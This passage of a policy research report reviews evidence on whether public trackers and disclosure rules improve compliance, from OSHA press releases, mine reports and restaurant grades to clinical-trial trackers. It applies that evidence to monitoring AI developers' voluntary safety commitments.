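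Publicity added a good deal when it accompanied direct delivery. The factory experiment is the only one that compared public and private versions of the same message, and the public version worked more than twice as well. If the plants had been breaking the rules through carelessness, a private phone call should have worked about as well as a Weibo post. The gap suggests that many of them, or the regulators who let them off, were weighing the consequences.

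### What applies to AI developers

AI researchers may read a tracker that legislators have never heard of. These experiments suggest a remedy that is easy to apply: the tracker's operator should send each finding to the company concerned and to people who can act on it, and should specify exactly which document is missing. A reminder alone will probably have less effect on large AI developers than it had on medical researchers, who may well forget a clinical trial that ended years ago. Large AI developers employ policy staff and lawyers who know which commitments the company has signed.

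The size of the effects is much harder to apply to AI developers, because the Chinese results depended on a government that had set the rules and could punish officials who ignored them. In Anderson and colleagues' theory, outside monitoring improves compliance only if the penalty for an official, such as a lost promotion, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt likewise expect monitoring to achieve nothing unless the authority that made the rule wants people to follow it. An AI developer that signs a voluntary commitment has no superior of this kind. A legislature might act on a tracker's findings or ignore them, and a local Chinese regulator's fear of street protests has no obvious equivalent in an AI company's relations with Washington or London.

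The fact-checking and spam experiments are closer to AI developers' situation, because the main threat in both was to reputation. They give some reason to think that a threat to reputation alone can change behaviour. But they are also the weakest evidence of the group, because the fact-checking experiment recorded so few cases and the firms in the spam experiment may have welcomed the information.

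AI developers also differ from these subjects in size. Nyhan and Reifler chose state legislators partly because newspapers seldom write about them, so one bad story makes up a large part of their coverage. They expected members of Congress to be less sensitive. OpenAI and Google are in the news every day, so a poor grade from a watchdog is easily lost among other stories. In the Chinese ratings, cities whose economies depended on a few large firms responded least, although Anderson and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory. A tracker may therefore have more influence on the lesser-known signatories of the Seoul commitments than on the companies with the most capable models.

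How much an organisation is asked to do also matters. Cities had to publish records, trial organisers had to fill in a form, and factories had to switch on equipment they already owned. Publishing a safety framework or a system card is a roughly similar task. None of these experiments tested whether publicity can make anyone give up as much as a developer would by holding back a finished model. The factory experiment does show that outside pressure can improve conduct as well as paperwork, but government monitors recorded that conduct every hour. Outsiders have no similar record of the tests that an AI developer runs before a release.

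The experiments also provide almost no evidence on whether tracking leads companies to weaken their promises. An AI developer can edit its safety framework whenever it likes, but a Chinese city cannot rewrite the central government's rules and a factory cannot relax its emission standard. Only the legislators could do something comparable, by making vaguer statements. Nyhan and Reifler found no drop in the amount of news coverage the warned legislators received or in the size of their websites, so the letters probably did not silence them. They did not check whether the legislators made fewer specific claims, though they acknowledge this is possible.

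An experiment on AI developers themselves would be difficult because there are so few of them. Suppose tracking raised the share of companies keeping a promise from 50% to 70%. With ten tracked companies and ten untracked ones, we would expect seven of the tracked companies and five of the untracked ones to keep it, and a difference that small often arises by chance. The untracked companies would also see the tracker and might improve in case they were tracked next, as the unrated Chinese cities seem to have done.

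Randomising promises would be more practical than randomising companies. If twenty companies had each made ten promises that outsiders could check, a tracker's operator would have 200 promises to study. When some fell overdue, the operator could choose at random which to raise privately with the company, which to publicise, and which to leave alone for a few months. A company that received a complaint about one promise might act on its others too, which would make the measured effect too small. But the operator would learn whether public notice works better than private notice for AI developers. So far, only the factory experiment has compared the two.

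## Natural experiments with disclosure laws and public naming

Governments and campaigners rarely choose their targets at random, so researchers usually study disclosure laws and public naming through natural experiments. These are less reliable than randomised experiments, but they include large companies, and in several, researchers measured injuries, illnesses or tax payments as well as compliance with a rule. Two famous successes among them looked much weaker once other researchers checked the results.

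### Naming companies that broke the rules

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications (Safety+Health, *'Regulation by Shaming'*, 2020). David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, hoped they would deter other companies in the same industry and area (Insurance Journal, *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety*, 2020).

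Sites fined just above the $40,000 cut-off could expect a press release and those fined just below it could not, although their offences were probably about equally serious. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this difference to estimate how a press release affected other workplaces. They complied substantially better with the safety rules, and fewer of their workers got hurt. Compliance at nearby sites improved by 73%, according to Duke Sanford School of Public Policy's *One Press Release on OSHA Violations Yields Compliance Equal to 210 Inspections*. That was more than OSHA would have achieved by inspecting each of those sites directly. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release.

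OSHA finds violations only where it sends inspectors, so the estimate could be wrong if press releases changed which sites it inspected. Johnson sets out this problem formally in an online appendix. The fall in injuries helps address it, because workers get hurt whether or not an inspector comes.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved mainly to avoid costly responses from their workers. An American Economic Association article on the study adds that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the effect. The study is some of the best evidence that staff can act as enforcers. But OSHA could also fine the neighbouring employers for breaking safety rules, and a press release might have reminded them of that.

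A campaign by the charity ActionAid looks more like a public tracker, since ActionAid had no power to fine anyone. British law required companies to disclose where all their subsidiaries were. ActionAid checked which FTSE 100 companies, the largest on the London Stock Exchange, had not done so, and publicly pressured them. It also petitioned Companies House, the official company register, to enforce the rule, according to Tax Justice Network's *Public pressure works* (2014).

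Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde (2016), in *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior*, compared these companies with the rest of the FTSE 100 to see whether they disclosed more subsidiaries, avoided less tax and used tax havens less. An earlier abstract, *Public pressure and corporate tax behaviour*, reports that tax expense rose at the companies under scrutiny and concludes that the attention had changed the costs and benefits of avoiding tax.

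The rule required only a list of subsidiaries, so a company could have satisfied ActionAid by publishing one without changing its tax arrangements. Higher tax payments suggest that publicity changed costly behaviour as well as disclosure. The comparison is imperfect because companies that had not disclosed their subsidiaries may have been avoiding more tax to begin with, which gave them more room to change. Some with unusually low tax bills might have moved back towards the average without any campaign.

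ActionAid could also point to a law and ask an official body to enforce it. A watchdog that finds that an AI developer has broken a voluntary commitment usually has no official body to petition.

### Putting public facts in front of the right readers

Trackers of AI developers mostly collect material that is already public, so it is unclear whether they add anything. American mines provide a good test. The Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, even though those records were already public elsewhere.

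*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC with other mines. Including safety records in financial reports reduced both injuries and citations, the notices inspectors issue for violations. An earlier abstract by Christensen and colleagues puts both reductions at about 11%. A working-paper version covering 151 registered mine owners found a 13% fall in injuries, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*.

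Labour productivity also fell at these mines, which makes the safety improvement more believable, because a company that had only improved its paperwork would have had no reason to dig less coal or ore per worker. The mine owners seem to have accepted a continuing cost, whereas most of the randomised experiments involved only cheap changes.

Investors are the most likely reason. Share prices and mutual fund holdings both suggest that the reports made investors more aware of safety problems. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the research, found that companies lost 0.39% of their value on average when they disclosed an "imminent danger order", which an inspector issues when miners face an immediate threat.

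The mine study therefore supports the idea that a tracker can help by putting known facts where powerful people will see them. It is weaker evidence that a tracker on a watchdog's website would help, because few investors have any reason to visit one.

Evidence from drinking water is less clear about whether delivering information directly to households helps. The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act require American water suppliers to prepare annual reports for their customers on contaminant levels and violations. Large suppliers must mail the reports to households, while small ones only have to compile the data and provide it on request, as Resources' *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* explains.

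In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) used this difference to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The mailing rule reduced total violations by 30% to 44% among the larger suppliers, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. These are big effects, but large suppliers have more money and staff than small ones, so they might have improved faster anyway.

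A national follow-up supports only part of the result. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, matched similar suppliers and studied three methods of disclosure. The basic duty to disclose reduced health violations. Mailing the reports or posting them online may have reduced violations further, but this effect appeared in only some of the statistical models.

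If the mailing mattered little, customers' anger may not have been the main cause. Perhaps compiling the report made the suppliers' managers look closely at their own violations for the first time. *Full Disclosure* describes a similar effect on chief executives who had to sign their companies' pollution figures. A public tracker would lose this benefit if outsiders compiled the facts, but might keep it if each AI developer filled in its own entry.

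### The restaurant grades reconsidered

*Full Disclosure* presents the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows as its main example of successful disclosure, based on evidence from *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003). That paper's most important finding has since come into serious doubt.

In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county voted for hygiene grades in December, and they took effect the following month. Jin and Leslie obtained the results of every inspection, the sales tax records of individual restaurants, and monthly hospital admissions across California. They found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Customers also seemed to care about the grades. Before they were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score, but afterwards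 an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

For several months, some cities in the county let restaurants choose whether to display their grades. Scores improved almost as much there as in cities that required display. This fits the theory that customers treat a missing grade as a bad sign, although Jin and Leslie warn that these restaurants may have improved because they expected display to become compulsory soon.

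Scores might have risen because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could ruin a business, rather than because kitchens were cleaner. Hospital records were meant to test this, and they showed a 20% fall in admissions for foodborne illnesses.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced that result and then showed why it was probably wrong. They expanded the hospital data from five years to 26 and collected reports of illnesses that laboratories had confirmed. In the years before the grades, southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Illness then fell across the whole region as egg producers adopted stricter safety measures. Orange County, which had no restaurant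 grades, followed almost the same path as Los Angeles:

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles County | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had spared. Ho and colleagues ran the same calculation as if the other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found nearly the same "effect" there, even though no policy had changed. When they used those counties as the comparison group for Los Angeles and corrected a flaw in the original model, the benefit of the grades disappeared.

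Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, maintain that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accept that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of southern California, and suggest that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, give good reasons to doubt this. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and illness had been falling there since 1994. The supposed effect also appeared across the region in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors had time to grade most of the roughly 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. The egg ranch explains both the timing and the geography much better.

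Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue, so diners may well have responded to the grades. More recent evidence from San Francisco also suggests that diners respond to hygiene ratings. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers working with the review site Yelp found that showing hygiene scores online reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by another 9% and made the restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

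But without the hospital result, higher inspection scores in the Los Angeles study could mean either that kitchens got cleaner or that inspectors became more lenient. A scorecard of AI developers has the same problem if its only evidence of progress is that its own grades have risen. Nobody re-examined the hospital result for nearly 15 years, and in that time nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades. Officials and commentators cited the result in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

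### Better figures without better conduct

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after bypass surgery, an operation that redirects blood around blocked arteries to the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania introduced similar report cards that November. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, so that hospitals would not look bad for taking difficult cases. But the adjustment could only use what was in the records, and a surgeon who examines a patient knows things about the patient's health that the records leave out.

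Suppose 100 patients look equally ill in their records, but their surgeon can tell that 80 of them have a 2% risk of dying and 20 have a 10% risk. If the surgeon operates on all of them, 3.6 will die on average. If the surgeon replaces the 20 sicker patients with 20 others who have a 2% risk, the average falls to 2. The published death rate drops from 3.6% to 2% though the surgery is no better, and 20 people who may have needed the operation most do not get it.

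Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found strong signs that something like this had happened. They used national insurance records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They measured how ill patients already were by how much hospital care each had needed in the previous year. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to patients elsewhere. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals could not select in the same way, showed no such change.

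Most usefully, the study followed all these heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack did worse after the report cards appeared. Their chance of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4%, and their chance of another heart attack rose by about half a point from 5.5%. Deaths among them also rose in one version of the analysis but not in another.

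Studies that looked only at patients who had bypass surgery reached a much more favorable conclusion about report cards. Dranove and colleagues reproduced this result with their own data, in which the share of bypass patients who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attribute the drop to healthier patients rather than better care. In a survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

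The report cards also had a benefit: more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues caution that they measured only the first few years and that publishing results could improve care in the long run, but they concluded that, overall, the report cards had made patients worse off.

Factories can improve their figures by changing how they count, just as surgeons could by changing whom they treated. The Toxics Release Inventory, created by a 1986 law, publishes the toxic emissions of more than 21,000 American industrial sites. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) reports that total releases were 21% lower in 2022 than in 2013, and releases into the air were 26% lower. This trend alone cannot show that publication made factories cleaner, because it includes no comparison with similar factories that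 did not have to report. There is also some doubt about whether the reductions were real, because the companies supply the figures themselves.

Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Reported emissions had fallen sharply, but the monitors did not always show similar reductions. They also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many collections of real measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Numbers people guess or invent often don't follow it. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid didn't follow it, which suggests that plants were not reporting those chemicals accurately. The test can't distinguish deliberate cheating from careless estimates.

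Journalists have found both overstated and understated pollution in the inventory. ProPublica once investigated what looked like flagrant and dangerous pollution and found that the data were false. Another ProPublica investigation covered big polluters that had estimated their emissions with methods the government knew were often unreliable. Air monitors at coke works, chemical plants and other sites showed far higher emissions than the estimates, according to a summary in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution. Real Emissions Are Far Worse*.

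Self-reported figures can become more accurate. Iverson and colleagues, in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that companies reported their lead emissions more accurately after the EPA introduced a new rule, even though the risk of an audit and the expected penalties had apparently fallen. They suggest that the rule led companies to invest in better measurement, and that growing public concern about lead may have helped.

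A system card is much like an entry in this inventory, because the AI developer chooses how to run the tests, runs them and writes up the results. If reported results improve after a tracker starts scoring them, the model may be safer, or the developer may have found a way to test it that makes it look safer.

### What the successes have in common

The press releases, mine reports, water reports and ActionAid's campaign all concerned duties that an outsider could check, such as following a workplace safety rule or listing every subsidiary. The law set a minimum standard in each case, so people learned from the publicity that a company had failed to meet a standard it had not set for itself. Workers could then put pressure on a dangerous employer, investors could sell a mining company's shares, and Companies House could demand a missing list.

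These three features do not guarantee success. The Los Angeles restaurants had all of them, because inspectors scored each kitchen against legal standards and diners could eat elsewhere, yet the best evidence now shows no detectable effect on illness. The features also tend to occur together, so a handful of studies cannot show which matters most. Still, two of the failures lacked a required standard. Factories had to publish their emissions, but the inventory itself set no limit on them. Patients and insurers could avoid a surgeon with a high death rate, but no rule set an acceptable rate or required surgeons to take difficult cases.

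Who produces the evidence also matters. Government inspectors recorded the violations in workplaces and mines, and injuries also fell, which gave researchers a second measure. Factories wrote their own emission reports, and surgeons influenced their own death rates by choosing which patients to treat. In those two cases, the published figures improved more than actual conduct did. The water study is less reliable than the mine study because American water suppliers do much of their own testing.

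Voluntary AI commitments have few of these strengths. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by a certain date is easy to check, but each company sets its own framework's requirements and usually tests its own models against them. Investors, staff and customers could act on a bad report, though they have less information than the readers of a mine's safety record. The disclosure laws in California and New York provide part of the legal minimum that voluntary commitments lack, much as the law on clinical trials does for medical researchers.

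None of the companies in these studies could rewrite the rules they were publicly judged by, so the studies provide little evidence on whether tracking leads companies to weaken their commitments. The closest example is the surgeons, who could not change how New York calculated a death rate and instead changed which patients counted towards it. xAI defended its coding model in a similar way, leaving its honesty rule in place and arguing that the model fell outside it.

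## The record of clinical-trial trackers

Since 2018 a team at the University of Oxford has run two public, automated trackers that list clinical trials with overdue results and name the organisations responsible. One is based on American law and the other on European rules. A British parliamentary committee acted on the European problem while the American regulator did very little, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of a tracker from the effect of an enforcer. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because the tracked trials were not chosen at random, but it covers thousands of trials over eight years.

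### The duty to post results

Doctors and patients rely on trial results when they choose treatments. If researchers publish only the trials that went well, a drug looks better than it is. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) therefore requires the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on the register ClinicalTrials.gov. A trial's sponsor is usually the company, university or hospital in charge of it. The results are due within one year of the "primary completion date", the day the last participant has the final check of the trial's main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, can fine offenders more than $10,000 a day. European rules similarly require drug trial results to be posted on the EU's register within 12 months of the trial's end.

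For ten years the American law was too vague for anyone to audit. The Oxford team's *New lawsuit against US Government cites FDAAA Tracker* (Bennett Institute, 2018) explains that there was no official interpretation of which trials the law covered. The government published one, the Final Rule, in 2016, and it took effect in January 2017. It defined the covered trials by facts that mostly appear in the register, so a computer could apply the definition. Results from the first trials under the rule were due in January 2018, and the FDAAA TrialsTracker went online on 19 February.

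### From a register entry to an overdue flag

The tracker's rules, as Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* and the team's published research describe them, work roughly like this:

1. The software downloads the whole register.
2. It picks out the trials that the law covers. These are mostly trials of drugs and devices, so a study of a surgical technique or a talking treatment is usually exempt. The register's staff know which trials qualify but do not publish the list, so the software works it out from other fields. If the fields are missing or contradictory, it leaves the trial out.
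3. It sets a due date one year after the primary completion date. If the sponsor has a certificate allowing a delay, the software adds two years.
4. It waits another 30 days, because the register may need that long to display new results. If the sponsor has still submitted nothing, the software marks the trial as overdue.
5. It ranks sponsors by how many of their due trials have results.
6. For each further day without results, it adds $11,569 to a running total of the fines that the government could have imposed.

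In an invented example, a drug trial at an American university began in 2022, and the last patient had the final check of the main outcome on 15 March 2024. The researchers planned to follow the patients for two more years, but the results were still due a year after that check, on 15 March 2025. The tracker waited until 14 April to mark the trial as overdue. If the university had still submitted nothing 100 days later, on 23 July, the trial would have added $1,156,900 to the total. Once the results arrived, the label would have changed to "Reported (late)".

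Publishing the results in a medical journal would not have protected the university from a fine, because the law requires them on the register. An out-of-date entry would not have been an excuse either, because the law makes sponsors responsible for keeping their entries accurate. But the tracker's figure is the most the university could have owed. The FDA has to send a formal notice and wait 30 days before it can fine anyone, and the tracker calculates the fine as if the FDA had sent the notice as soon as the university missed the deadline.

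The tracker measures only whether results are posted on time, not their quality. That matters less in the United States than it might elsewhere, because the register's staff review each submission and the results must follow a standard format.

### What happened to American reporting

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), used the tracker's method to examine all 4,209 trials whose results were due by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them, or 40.9%. Including late results raised the figure to 63.8%, and the remaining 1,523 trials had no results posted. The share posted on time had stopped rising in July 2018, five months after the tracker's launch. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. Possible fines had passed $4 billion in total,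 but DeVito and colleagues found no record that the FDA had collected any.

*Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, a follow-up by DeVito and Goldacre, found that 39.5% of trials were reported on time in January 2021, slightly lower than before. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills published later counts from the tracker in *Update on Enforcing Reporting Requirements for Clinical Trials* (2024) and an earlier article. Malički, Nachev and colleagues (2025) give the April 2025 count in *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. They describe it as reporting within one year, but it almost certainly includes late results, as the newsletter's figures do. The latest figure comes from TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*.

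| Date | Trials due | Results posted, on time or late | Trials still missing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 4,209 | 63.8% | 1,523 |
| January 2021 | 8,863 | 68.8% | 2,764 |
| October 2023 | 19,429 | 77.7% | 4,334 |
| February 2024 | 20,855 | 77.4% | 4,720 |
| April 2025 | 25,691 | 78.0% | 5,652 |
| May 2026 | not given | 78.5% | not given |

Much of the rise from 64% to 78% may be due to sponsors having had more time to post late results. The oldest trials in the count were only about 20 months past their deadline in September 2019, but more than seven years past it by April 2025. The share of trials reported on time is not affected by this extra time, and it did not improve between 2019 and 2021. Since late 2023, even the share that includes late results has barely changed, while the number of trials with missing results has kept growing.

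Even so, reporting might have been worse without the tracker. It went online a month after the first deadlines under the Final Rule, so there is almost no earlier period to compare with. Prayle and colleagues had found in 2012 that only 22% of trials had reported results, but they included many trials that the law did not cover. Within a year of the launch, the Oxford team had heard from many sponsors who used the tracker to keep up with their own trials, according to the Bennett Institute's *FDAAA TrialsTracker*. But the tracker clearly did not bring about general compliance with a law that carried large fines.

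Some of the failure seems to come from a shortage of experience or staff. In the January 2021 data, 66.5% of trials in the quarter from sponsors with the most registered studies were on time, compared with 19.4% in the quarter from sponsors with the fewest. A hospital that runs one trial every few years may not have anyone who knows the rules. The leading AI developers resemble the large sponsors, so they have much less of an excuse.

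But large institutions do not always report their results. According to TranspariMED, some of the world's largest drug companies fully complied with the law in 2020, while the University of Virginia had posted no results for 21 of the 30 trials whose results were due, and the University of Chicago had posted none for 12 of its 32.

### A regulator that rarely acts

A sponsor that appeared on the tracker had little reason to expect a penalty. The FDA first sends a warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor does not respond adequately, the FDA may send a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and the sponsor then has 30 days before the FDA can fine it. In 2018 the FDA told the Oxford team that its goal was "to achieve voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action".

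DeVito, in *The potential impact of FDA enforcement on clinical trial reporting*, describes the response to the FDA's first formal notice. The agency issued it in April 2021 to Acceleron, a small biotech company whose trial results were almost three years overdue. Acceleron submitted the results the next day. In the week after the notice, sponsors posted results for 91 trials, the highest weekly total on record. They posted at least 70 in each of the next few weeks, a level that had been rare, before reporting returned to normal.

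The tracker had listed overdue trials throughout, so it cannot explain a sudden rise that week. More likely, sponsors who had never expected the FDA to act came to think, briefly, that it might. OSHA's press releases had a similar effect on nearby employers, though the evidence here is a single burst with no comparison group. The decline also fits this explanation, because the threat soon faded. When the FDA issued Acceleron's notice, it disclosed that it had sent only about 40 pre-notices in total. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 by April 2026. That is an average of fewer than 40 a year since Acceleron's notice, while thousands of trials had missing results. In a typical year, a sponsor with an overdue trial had roughly a 1% chance of receiving even the first warning.

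In the model from the theory section, the tracker had raised the chance that someone notices a breach (p) almost to certainty, but the chance that an enforcer acts (q) stayed close to zero. The result matches the model's prediction for burdensome behaviour, and it also shows that writing a penalty into law does not ensure that anyone will enforce it.

In February 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to impose fines. In its reply a year later (FDA, 2024), the agency agreed to publish the pre-notices on a public dashboard but, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, refused the request for more enforcement.

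The FDA became more active in 2026. On 30 March it emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. It estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results, while the tracker's figure was 21.5%. TranspariMED blames the law for such differences, because the FDA has to search its own files on each trial to find out whether the law applies. The FDA can avoid that work by asking sponsors to check for themselves.

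Christopher Morten, a lawyer behind the petition, feared that the emails might be "more symbolic than substantive". TranspariMED, which had proposed the idea, expects the emails to bring in hundreds of missing results. It plans to obtain the list of recipients and publish the names of those that still have not complied. This would test much more clearly whether a reminder followed by publicity works.

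By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of formal notices had eight entries and showed no fines. The FDA sent two more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

People who wanted to change which trials the law covered cited the American tracker in a 2018 lawsuit against the US government. In February 2020 a federal court ruled that the duty to post results also covered trials from the decade before the Final Rule. A tracker can therefore influence the rules without changing the behaviour it records, although the plaintiffs might well have won without it.

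### British universities and a committee of MPs

The EU Trials Tracker launched later in 2018. Its method is similar but simpler. It finds trials that ended more than 12 months ago and checks whether the European register has their summary results. Its first survey found results for only 49.5% of the trials that should have had them, and universities did particularly badly.

British campaigners used these figures to press universities to post their missing results. The campaigners included TranspariMED, AllTrials and the British branch of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, whose students and academics also graded universities on their trial policies and records. Researchers at Oxford pressed universities too. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise science policy, held an inquiry in 2018. In January 2019 its chair wrote to more than fifty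 universities and other public bodies, telling them to post the missing results of their drug trials by the summer. The chair also said the committee would invite persistent offenders to explain themselves at a public hearing.

*Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) used the EU tracker to follow 20 large universities. In October 2018 the average university had posted results for 29% of its due trials. By June 2021 the average was 91%, and no university was below 70%. The University of Nottingham went from 1 of 17 trials to 51 of 54, and the University of Birmingham from 2 of 13 to 52 of 52.

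These averages give a university with one due trial the same weight as one with sixty. If we add up the trials instead, the universities had posted results for 119 of 232 due trials (51%) in 2018 and 737 of 796 (93%) in 2021. This is a smaller improvement in percentage points than the averages show, but 618 more trials had results.

The number of due trials also more than tripled. The EU tracker cannot identify a trial as overdue if the sponsor never marked it as finished, so a university could have kept overdue trials off its record by leaving old entries alone. Some of the added trials must have ended in the meantime, but such a large increase suggests that universities were also correcting neglected entries. If so, they exposed more of their trials to the tracker while they were under pressure.

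Universities' own policies on registering and reporting trials also got stronger. Keestra and colleagues scored each policy from 0 to 7. Among the 13 universities that verifiably changed their policies between 2018 and 2020, the average score rose from 1.8 to 4.9, and none of the policies that the researchers could compare scored lower than before. Universities could write these policies as they liked, much as AI developers write their safety frameworks, so they could have responded to scrutiny by weakening them. This is one of the few pieces of evidence on whether organisations do that, and here they did not. But the universities had less to gain from weakening their policies, because the European duty to post results would have applied regardless. The campaigners were also grading the policies, which gave universities a reason to improve the wording.

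### Was it the committee?

Keestra and colleagues credit political pressure for most of the improvement. One of them, Till Bruckner, founded TranspariMED, so he was assessing the results of his own campaign. But the figures come from a public tracker and can be compared with those for two other groups.

| Trials | Date | Average or total share with results |
|---|---|---|
| 20 UK universities, European register | October 2018 | 29% |
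| The same 20 universities, European register | June 2021 | 91% |
| 26 major European research institutions, European register | Published by early 2022 | 28% |
| 30 UK universities, American register | October 2020 | 10% |

The European institutions are the more useful comparison. Their trials were subject to the same European duty and appeared on the same tracker, but the committee of British MPs had no power over them. If the tracker had been enough, they should have improved as well. Their low average suggests that British universities needed more than a public listing to improve, although the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as funding and the practices of national regulators.

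Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2021) found in *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* that the universities had posted no results on this American register for 1,468 of 1,634 finished trials. The parliamentary committee's letter had not mentioned the register. But only four of the 1,468 trials had broken American law, the EU tracker did not cover them, and some may have had results on the European register instead. So the universities may have left results unposted because nobody in Parliament was asking for them, because no law applied, or because no tracker listed the trials. The comparison fits the prediction that organisations improve what outsiders measure and leave similar work undone, but it cannot show which reason mattered most.

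Another possible cause is a joint letter that the European Commission, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the heads of the national regulators sent in mid-2019, reminding sponsors to post their results. The letter probably helped, which makes the effect of the British committee harder to isolate. But it went to sponsors throughout the EU, so it cannot easily explain why British universities pulled so far ahead.

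New staff and better routines can produce a change of this size. At Johns Hopkins University School of Medicine in the United States, a compliance programme reduced the share of trials breaking registration and reporting rules from 44% in 2015 to 2% in 2020, as Franzen and colleagues note. The 2015 baseline was three years before the American tracker existed. In Britain, Imperial College London left its written policy unchanged but started running workshops and sending researchers reminders when results were due. But a university has to decide to pay for new staff, and the committee's deadline may have prompted that decision. If it did, the political pressure worked through the new staff.

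Differences between the registers may also explain part of the gap between Britain and the United States. American sponsors have to fill in standard tables that the register's staff then check, so each overdue trial probably takes more work to fix. European sponsors upload a summary. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that European regulators do not appear to check whether these summaries contain everything the law requires. Some summaries lack basic results. A university hurrying to meet a summer deadline could therefore have achieved a perfect score with incomplete reports.

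Despite these alternative explanations, the committee still looks like an important cause, and probably the main reason, that British universities did so much better than others in Europe. The tracker helped in a different way, by giving campaigners figures for each university and giving the universities a list of what was missing. Monitoring compliance by hand at hundreds of sponsors would have been hard.

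The committee managed this without fining anyone. It had a deadline, a list of organisations and a date for a public hearing. A legislature could send AI developers a similar letter about a missing safety framework or system card, but it would have less influence over a rich company based abroad than the committee had over British universities, which depend heavily on public research money.

### Europe after the British episode

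Reporting also improved across the whole European register, from 50% in January 2018 to 84% in September 2023, according to figures that Franzen and colleagues cite. Unlike the American tracker, the European one started with many old trials, so extra time to report probably explains less of this rise. British universities and reminders from national regulators both contributed to it. Bruckner has repeatedly found such reminders effective.

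The EU has since introduced a new law and a new register, and campaigners had to start again. In May 2026 TranspariMED publicised a study that found half of the trials under the new law were in breach of it. Twenty health groups wrote to the EMA in June, and the agency announced new measures in July. Sponsors now receive automatic reminders before, on and after the due date, and the national regulators, who enforce the law, can see which trials are overdue. A few months earlier, one regulator had told TranspariMED that it could not identify overdue trials.

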